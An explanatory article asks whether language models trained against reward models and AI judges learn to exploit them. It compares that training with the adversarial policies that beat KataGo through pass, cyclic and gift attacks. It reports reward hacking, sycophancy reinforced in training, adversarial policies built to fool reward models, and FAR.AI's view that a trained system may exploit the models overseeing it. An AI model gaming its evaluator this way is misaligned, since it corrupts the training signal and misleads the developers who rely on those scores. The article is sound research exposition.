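# Do policies trained against reward models and AI judges become adversarial exploiters?

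## What is a learned evaluator, and what counts as exploiting one?

Developers often train a language model using scores from a second model. The first model answers a prompt, the second scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scores can rise because the answers get better or because the first model learns to produce answers that the second overrates, and the scores alone do not show which has happened.

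Programs much weaker than KataGo, a superhuman Go program, have beaten it after training against a fixed copy of it. A language model trained against a fixed scorer seems to be in a similar position, which gives some reason to expect it to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Testing that comparison requires precise definitions, because people use "exploitation" to mean several different things.

### Policies and rewards

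Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the policy earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. The algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to points and lowers the probability of the rest, and after many rounds the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold.

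For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) works through this correspondence and finds that the reward is missing. No set of rules settles whether an explanation of a diagnosis is good, the way the rules of Go settle who won, so developers have to build the reward from data. They usually score the whole answer once.

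A *learned evaluator* is any trained model whose score serves as that reward. The term covers reward models, AI judges and model-based verifiers.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and a language model with a modified last layer learns to output a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons, is that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

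P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training then minimizes, over all the recorded choices,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong dominate the learning. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. A score of 7 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

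The loss also covers only the answers that people compared. A policy can write many answers unlike any in the comparison data, and the reward model will still score them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward models' failures largely to this limited coverage.

### AI judges, rubrics and verifiers

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades answers, either from a prompt alone or after some fine-tuning for the job. The developer writes grading instructions, supplies the question with one or two answers, and converts the verdict into a reward. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Bias is the greater worry in a training signal because it skews rewards in the same direction every time, which an optimizer can exploit, while noise tends to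 average out over thousands of samples.

Many judges now work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a specific prompt. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its rubric has ten criteria, including that the response includes exactly five artifacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the language is engaging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, and the judge returns yes or no for each. A criterion that describes a fault counts as met when the response avoids the fault. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1.

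A *model-based verifier* only judges whether an answer is correct, typically by comparing it with a reference answer. It helps when a simple program would fail to recognize two ways of writing the same formula as equivalent.

One model's training can use all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and engineering questions. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model that reasons in text compares each response with a fixed reference response, and a rubric-based judge grades research reports. In a separate test, the model-based verifiers outperformed a standard rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0 percent over 450 training steps, so a learned evaluator may be worth using even where a rule exists.

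Mostly, though, developers turn to AI judges because no fixed rule can score the answer. A program can run code or compare a final number, but *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that open-ended tasks rarely have one correct answer, and that the quality of an explanation or a recommendation depends on several things, such as factuality, completeness and style. Human labels are the older solution, but they are expensive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, says that the company replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with a rubric-guided judge, which needed only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but warns that companies only partly document these practices.

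### The objective

Whatever the evaluator, the standard objective has the same two terms. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy, normally a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. Training tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference. The divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers the policy writes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows fast when the policy often writes answers that the reference would almost never write. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

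This objective has a known optimum, which shows what the penalty can and cannot do:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose one answer scores 0.2 higher than another. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by about 7 when β is 0.1, and by nearly 500 million when β is 0.01. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but coefficients can be small. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports using 0.001 in the final stage.

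True quality enters the formula only through r. The penalty discourages unusual answers regardless of their quality, and it does little to discourage a bad answer that the original model already gave fairly often.

### From scores to updates

Many developers turn the scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a lighter variant of an older algorithm. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the evaluator scores each. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every answer:

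advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The group's average replaces the extra model that older methods trained to predict the expected reward.

If four answers in a group of eight pass and four fail, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Lambert observes that this extra weight on rare passes can be valuable on hard problems, where a single correct solution among many failures carries most of the information. A single pass that is a grading error gets the same extra weight. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so a flaw in the evaluator has no effect until at least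 one answer happens to trigger it.

### What counts as an exploit

To call a score wrong, one needs something better to compare it with. The *gold standard* is that better measure of quality, which the training never sees. An *exploit* is, loosely, an output that the evaluator scores highly and the gold standard scores poorly. Bukharin and colleagues make this precise with pairs. Output A exploits the evaluator, relative to output B, if

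r(x, A) > r(x, B) while gold(x, A) < gold(x, B)

In words, the evaluator prefers A and the gold standard prefers B, where "prefers" means only "gives the higher score to".

In an invented example, a medical question has a rubric with three criteria. Answer A names the right drug, gives the dose but not how often to take it, and ends with a vague line about the usual precautions. Answer B names the right drug and gives both dose and frequency, but doesn't mention alcohol. The judge is lenient with A.

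| Criterion (weight) | A, judge | A, gold | B, judge | B, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug (5) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| States the dose and how often to take it (3) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Warns against alcohol (2) | yes | no | no | no |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The judge scores A 0.2 higher than B, but the gold standard scores B 0.3 higher than A. If A and B form a GRPO group of two, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. Gold scores would reverse the signs, so this update pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. If the judge had also credited B with the missing alcohol warning, it would have made more mistakes, but both answers would have scored 1.0 and the update would have been zero. An evaluator's errors distort GRPO updates when they affect the answers in a group unequally.

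The pairwise definition is loose, since two answers of nearly equal quality can meet it by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a stricter test for their synthetic experiments. The evaluator must score the output above the average for the starting model's answers, and the output's gold-standard score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for those answers.

Researchers must choose what to use as the gold standard. In synthetic experiments, a larger reward model often stands in for human judgment. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models, which agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. They also show that the choice of gold standard determines what can count as an error. If the gold standard applies the judge's rubric more carefully, only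 the judge's misreadings count. If it compares overall quality without the rubric, the rubric's omissions count too.

*Reward hacking* describes the behaviour of a whole policy that gains reward through such errors instead of through the intended behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Some policy therefore hacks practically any evaluator, so what matters is whether training produces such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, which compares the outcome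 with that of an ordinary starting policy. In its traffic example, the stand-in reward is average speed and the true aim is short commutes. Automated cars raise the average speed by blocking the highway on-ramps, which makes commutes longer than under typical human driving.

An exploit is specific to one evaluator at one time. A *frozen evaluator* does not change while the policy trains against it, so the policy can keep earning reward from the same weakness. Developers usually train a reward model and then freeze it, and this arrangement most resembles playing against a fixed Go program. In *DeepSeek-V4*, by contrast, the policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging alongside its answers. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a judge that shares the policy's weights may well share its blind spots.

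### Having errors, reaching them and searching for them

Much of the disagreement about exploitation comes from treating three different facts as one.

An evaluator can have errors that no policy exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges disagreed with their panel on answers from a model that had not yet trained against any of them. In 10.3 percent of its medical judgments and 19.8 percent of its science judgments, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8 and 5.5 percent. These rates measure the judges' errors but not what a policy would do with them.

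A policy can also learn to exploit an evaluator's errors when its objective has no term that specifically rewards finding them. Some of the answers it samples score well because of those errors, and the update reinforces them like any other high-scoring answers. This is how *overoptimization* usually happens, where the evaluator's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

An *adversarial policy*, by contrast, is trained specifically to make one fixed evaluator fail. Bukharin and colleagues built one by rewarding a policy with the target reward model's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score, provided that the target's score stayed above a threshold. The policy therefore got the most reward for answers that the target scored high and the second model, which stood in for the gold standard, scored low.

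In their synthetic setting, the researchers compared this adversarial policy with an ordinary one that they deliberately trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The adversarial policy produced exploits on 100 percent of unseen prompts, even by the strict definition. The overtrained policy did so on 7.6 percent by the loose definition and 1.3 percent by the strict one. Some of that gap arises because the adversarial policy had four attempts per prompt and the researchers kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most, but the gap is still very large. The reward model held up on most prompts under ordinary training, even well past the best stopping point, although the same kind of model failed on every prompt under a directed search.

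## How were superhuman Go programs beaten by weaker adversaries?

Games are a good place to study adversarial policies because the rules determine who won. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) began with contests between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both robots for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which programs improve by playing copies or earlier versions of themselves. Gleave's team froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long. The new blocker had no access to the runner's network. It received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive if it won and negative otherwise.

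The adversarial blocker won 86 percent of contests, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary blocker, and it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. When the researchers fed the runner a false view in which its opponent always stood at a typical starting position, the runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time, but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78 percent of contests instead of 47. So the adversary won because of what the runner observed, not because it physically blocked the runner. Unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the wins, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time.

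Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. These robots were worse at their sport than people are, so weak play could still explain their failures.

### Attacking a program that plays better than people

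Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out a general way to test stronger players. If one player's policy never changes, a two-player game becomes an ordinary learning problem for the other. The policy that does best in that problem is the *best response*. The frozen player's weakness is then the gap between the result that perfect play would guarantee, v*, and its own result against the best response:

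gap = v* − v(π, best response to π)

*Exploitability* is the average of this gap over the two sides of the game. Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, which has about 10^170 decision points, so Timbers and colleagues trained an approximate one. They also noted that exploitability is a crude measure, because a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggested also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning strategy, which turned out to be more informative in Go.

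Their own Go target was a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report that the attack won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it used a moderate amount. They estimated the replica's strength as between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman, so it may not have been superhuman. They instead attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time.

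KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from these outputs, or it can search first, following likely moves and replies and evaluating the positions they lead to. Each *visit* adds one position to the search. The researchers estimated that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move.

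They froze this version and trained an adversary using KataGo's own training method, with a few changes. The adversary had a small network that needed about one-fiftieth of the computation per position, and it started with random weights. It played its training games against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

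The adversary also searched differently. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict the reply at every position in its search where it was KataGo's turn. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need to read its weights. The predictions were slightly wrong whenever the real KataGo searched before moving. A more exact variant reran KataGo's search at each of these positions, which took much more compute.

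A random network loses almost every game to a superhuman one, so it learns little from the results. The researchers therefore used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers had published its full training history, so the adversary could start against an early version and move to a stronger opponent once it won more than half of its games. The longest curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used later and later versions of KataGo without search, and the rest used the final version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

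### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Each player aims to control more of the board, counting both their stones and the empty areas that only their stones surround. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

At the end of a Go game, there are often doomed stones stranded inside the other side's territory. Human players agree to remove them before counting. The computer rules used in the research remove them only where the surrounding stones could never be captured. Elsewhere, the stranded stones stay on the board, and the empty area next to them counts for neither player.

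The first adversary took advantage of this by securing one corner and leaving a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo passed without clearing those stones away, the adversary passed too, and the corner was enough to win. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, one move before it lost by about 86.

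Some observers suspected that KataGo was only following the human convention, under which it would have won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these computer rules. That answers the charge of unfairness, but the attack worked only when KataGo did little search. When KataGo searched 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, or to 88 percent if it used the more exact forecast of KataGo's replies. The adversary could not beat KataGo at 32 visits or more, so the pass attack never succeeded against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

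This attack was also easy to block. The researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside its own provably safe territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule also stops KataGo from passing when it should, as in standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the unpatched one.

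### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. Understanding it requires only the rule for capture. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which survives as long as it touches at least one empty point. The opponent captures the group by filling the last of those points.

The adversary first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, which gives the *cyclic attack* its name. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it fewer and fewer empty points. KataGo could save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The ring usually contains enough stones that losing it decides the game.

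A Go expert on the research team analyzed one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. Even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

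David Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the weakness arises because the network counts the empty points touching a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a closed ring, nothing marks where the count began, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. Tests on KataGo's network fit this idea. When researchers broke a ring by changing one or two stones, the network's evaluation shifted dramatically, even though the best next moves stayed the same and the score barely changed.

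Search helped KataGo much less here than it had against the pass attack. These are the results for KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested. These positions came from games it had lost at 1 million visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won.

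Neither adversary plays Go well in general. A novice among the researchers beat both, the pass adversary overwhelmingly and the cyclic adversary by a smaller margin. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice. These tests put it at a slight disadvantage, because its search predicted the humans' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much, since their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

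Human play provides the best evidence that the attack works without access to KataGo's network, which the adversary consults while it searches. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

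The attack also works on other programs, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights. The cyclic adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. People who learned the method have since beaten both, as well as FineArt and Sai.

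### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions, many of which he had chosen or edited by hand. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won only 5.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits of search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the patched versions. It won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings of stones.

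Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Several of the researchers worked at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute that has also drawn conclusions about reward models from the Go results. The first defence was more of Wu's patching, which had grown to take up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. After a year of this, a newly trained cyclic adversary still won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 27 percent at 65,536.

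A second new adversary exploited a different flaw by inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a spot where taking one back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly when KataGo searched more.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. But a different cyclic adversary, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, then beat the May 2024 KataGo in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536 visits.

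For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. The final KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against most of the time if it searched at least 16 visits. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The final KataGo was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the unpatched version at 4,096 visits.

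The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this local processing might explain KataGo's trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players. A cyclic adversary trained against it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits.

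The new network also made the same kind of mistake. In one constructed position that Black should win, it gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced that to 1.7 percent. Because the new network shares this flaw, convolution is an unlikely cause, and the most likely remaining explanation is self-play training or something more general about deep learning. Tseng and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which a network that mixes both designs handled a set of cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable.

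In May 2024 the KataGo project also began to release larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

### What it cost to find each flaw

These experiments show how much training it takes to find a weakness in KataGo, the measure that Timbers and colleagues had suggested. None of them measured what share of all Go positions KataGo misjudges.

Finding the pass flaw took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or only 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. Crude strategies sometimes worked too. An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. No such strategy worked well once KataGo had the passing rule.

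Finding the cyclic flaw took about a hundred times as much compute, 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at just under 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10 percent because they estimate that KataGo's training used more compute. Much of the adversary's compute went to the large amounts of search that KataGo did late in the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, and 94 percent after 1,206.

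The contrast is starker in games played, since the adversary found the flaw within about 1 million, while KataGo had played nearly 57 million against itself without fixing it. Rings are rare in normal play, and self-play did not particularly reward building them.

After each patch, finding the next successful attack cost less than finding the original cyclic attack had:

| Victim | Attack | New training (GPU-days) | Adversary's total compute as share of victim's | Adversary's win rate |
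|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no patch) | Cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 |
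| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 1,237 | 5% | 81% at 512 |

The later adversaries needed less training compute partly because most of them started from an earlier one that could already build rings. The separate adversary in the last row is a better test of how much compute an attack takes, because it started from a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it had no access to the eight intermediate versions of its victim. It still learned a cyclic attack, and it won over 60 percent of games at 256 visits after only about 500 GPU-days.

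Blocking a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo and 5,114 to train adversaries, about 18 times as many. A defender who could collect enough different attacks in advance might therefore succeed, and the researchers consider this possible. But the defender would also need compute to find those attacks, and an attacker who moves last needs only one that the defender missed.

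There is some evidence that patching narrowed the range of attacks that work. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend in their results that their adversary would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90 percent of games against the May 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. The cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 version built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer shapes still worked. The separate adversary in the table won only 4 percent of games when its victim used 4,096 visits. Another, trained starting from the finished cyclic adversary, won only 5 percent.

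Other results suggest that much of the flaw remained. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds had never played the December 2023 KataGo, yet it won 36 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits, so two separately patched programs still shared a weakness. Pelrine also tried copying the attacks by hand against that same KataGo. The attack with the fixed inner shape took over 20 tries to work at 512 visits, but the larger ring, which the researchers had found by attacking the May 2024 version, worked on the third try at 4,096 visits.

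## How is training against a reward model like attacking a Go program, and how is it different?

Each Go adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and earned reward by beating it. A language model trained on a frozen reward model also optimizes against a fixed network, and its reward is that network's output. FAR.AI drew this comparison in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) and concluded that policies are likely to exploit the models used to train them.

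### FAR.AI's argument

FAR.AI distinguishes the main system, which will eventually act in the world, from its helpers, the models that train or check it, such as reward models. Whether the main system comes to exploit a helper depends on its incentive and its ability to do so. The incentive is high when the helper's output is the training signal, because any error in the main system's favour then earns reward. The ability depends on compute and on what the main system can find out about the helper. It may have only a rough idea of how the helper works, or it may be able to query the helper or even read its weights. The main system need not intend to exploit the helper, since the "adversary" can be a fairly simple optimization process.

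FAR.AI applied these two criteria to five ways of training or checking an AI system:

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
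| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

*Scalable oversight* uses AI to help people supervise work they can't easily judge themselves, for instance by having two systems debate. It gets the same ratings as a plain reward model because the AI helper still supplies the reward. Imitation learning trains a model to match a fixed set of demonstrations, so the nearest thing to reward hacking is overfitting them, but performance is limited to around the human level.

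Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. Developers start with a model that imitates people, let it consult copies of itself about parts of a hard question, and then train a new model to imitate the result. The model does better if it avoids questions that its copies would get wrong, so its incentive to exploit them is low. But its ability to exploit them is high, because it may know a lot about its own weaknesses. Auditing tools only test the finished system and supply no reward, but some pressure to exploit them returns if developers respond to a failed test by adjusting the training and trying again.

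FAR.AI calls the table subjective. The ratings come from arguments like these, and no experiment measured them.

The other part of the case is that helpers are exploitable by default. Nearly a decade after researchers first described small changes to images that make a classifier err, such changes still fooled classifiers. One leading defence could guarantee the right answer for only 54.6 percent of images against changes too small for people to see, while the best model got 91 percent of unaltered images right. Language models remained exploitable after a lot of adversarial training. Go programs failed too, although they looked like a harder target because they are trained to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

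FAR.AI's essay also describes some limits to this argument. Most research on attacks studied settings very different from the training of advanced AI, and a helper may not need to be perfect if its mistakes do little harm. Developers can also update a reward model with new human feedback while the policy trains. One reply to FAR.AI is that training can tolerate exploits as long as people keep correcting them. FAR.AI worries that the policy may find exploits faster than people can respond, or may learn to fool them too.

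The evidence that learned systems are exploitable is strong, but almost all of it comes from attackers who set out to cause a failure. FAR.AI relies on the incentive rating to extend this evidence to ordinary training, and says that exploiting the helper is part of the main system's training objective. More precisely, the objective rewards high scores whether or not they are deserved. How often training finds undeserved scores depends on how it searches.

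### Comparing the two searches

The last column of this table shows how each difference affects the chance that ordinary training finds exploits, compared with the attacks on KataGo.

| | Attack on KataGo | Training on a learned evaluator | Effect on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Beat the victim | Raise a score that usually tracks quality | Less likely |
| Starting policy | Random network | Model that already writes sensible answers | Less likely for strange exploits, more likely for ordinary-looking ones |
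| KL penalty | None | Often, at varying strength | Somewhat less likely |
| Knowledge of the victim | Can run the victim's network on any position, even during play | Usually only the scores of finished answers | Less likely |
| Number of queries | 92,000 games (pass attack) or 1 million (cyclic attack) | Often tens of thousands of scored answers | Less likely in short runs |
| Length of the contest | Often over 200 moves, with the victim replying | One answer, one score | More likely |
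| Victim's earlier practice | 57 million games against itself | Usually a fixed set of comparisons | More likely |
| Visibility of failure | The rules decide who won | Nothing marks a wrong score | Less direct search, but exploits last longer |

The most important difference is probably the objective. KataGo's adversaries got no reward for playing well if they lost. Since they could not outplay KataGo, nearly all of their reward came from its blunders. A policy trained against a reward model can also earn reward by writing better answers, and there may be many easy improvements early in training.

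Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term *adversarial Goodhart* for the case where a policy actively manipulates the measure. The researchers did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were not powerful enough, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that are.

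The starting policy matters because training can only reinforce what the policy samples. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights partly to steer training toward finding weaknesses rather than simply producing a stronger Go player, but this meant they needed a curriculum of easier opponents. A language model needs no such curriculum, because the reward model's graded scores can rank even mediocre answers. The language model may never write the strange text that a reward model overrates most. But if it already sometimes flatters users or pads its answers, and the reward model scores those answers higher, training can reinforce these habits from the first step.

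The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out that the penalty also limits what the policy can learn, and that some developers now omit it when a fixed rule supplies the reward. They warn that omitting it when a learned evaluator supplies the reward risks reward hacking.

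Experiments have given different results on how much the penalty protects against reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did this 67.6 percent of the time without the penalty and 53.8 percent with it, but the penalty also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained the same kind of model against an AI judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first. They tried no penalty and four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking every time.

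A policy in ordinary training also has less information about the evaluator it is trained against. KataGo's adversary searched about 600 positions before each move, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies, so it could check whether a move was likely to work before playing it. A language model typically writes its whole answer before the evaluator sees any of it. It also gets fewer attempts in a short run. In their synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overtrained a policy for 150 steps, or at most about 38,000 scored answers. At 512 answers per step, a run would need about 2,000 steps to reach a million, the number of games it took to develop the cyclic attack.

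Other differences make the evaluator an easier target than KataGo. Ackermann and colleagues describe the standard setup as a single situation, the prompt, followed by a single action, the reply. The policy only has to produce one text that the evaluator overrates, and the evaluator has no later move to correct the error. KataGo had well over a hundred moves to save its ring of stones, so the cyclic adversary needed a plan that worked against a series of KataGo's moves.

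KataGo had also trained against opponents that were trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues expected this self-play to have already found and removed the easy exploits, leaving only harder ones. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons has had no such opponents, so unless its developers searched for easy exploits separately, some may remain when the policy starts training.

In Go, the adversary's reward comes from the rules, so fooling KataGo doesn't change how the game is scored. In language-model training, the victim is the reward model or judge, and it supplies the reward. The policy gets the same reward for a real improvement as for an error that raises the score equally, which makes its search for errors less direct. But developers see the same rising score either way, so they may not notice an exploit, and the policy can keep using it for the rest of the run. KataGo's estimates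 of who will win show how misleading a victim's evaluation can be. If someone had stopped the games it lost to the cyclic attack halfway and awarded them on those estimates, KataGo would have appeared to win most of them.

Determining which effects are larger requires training an ordinary policy and an adversarial one against the same reward model, since counting the rows of the table doesn't settle it.

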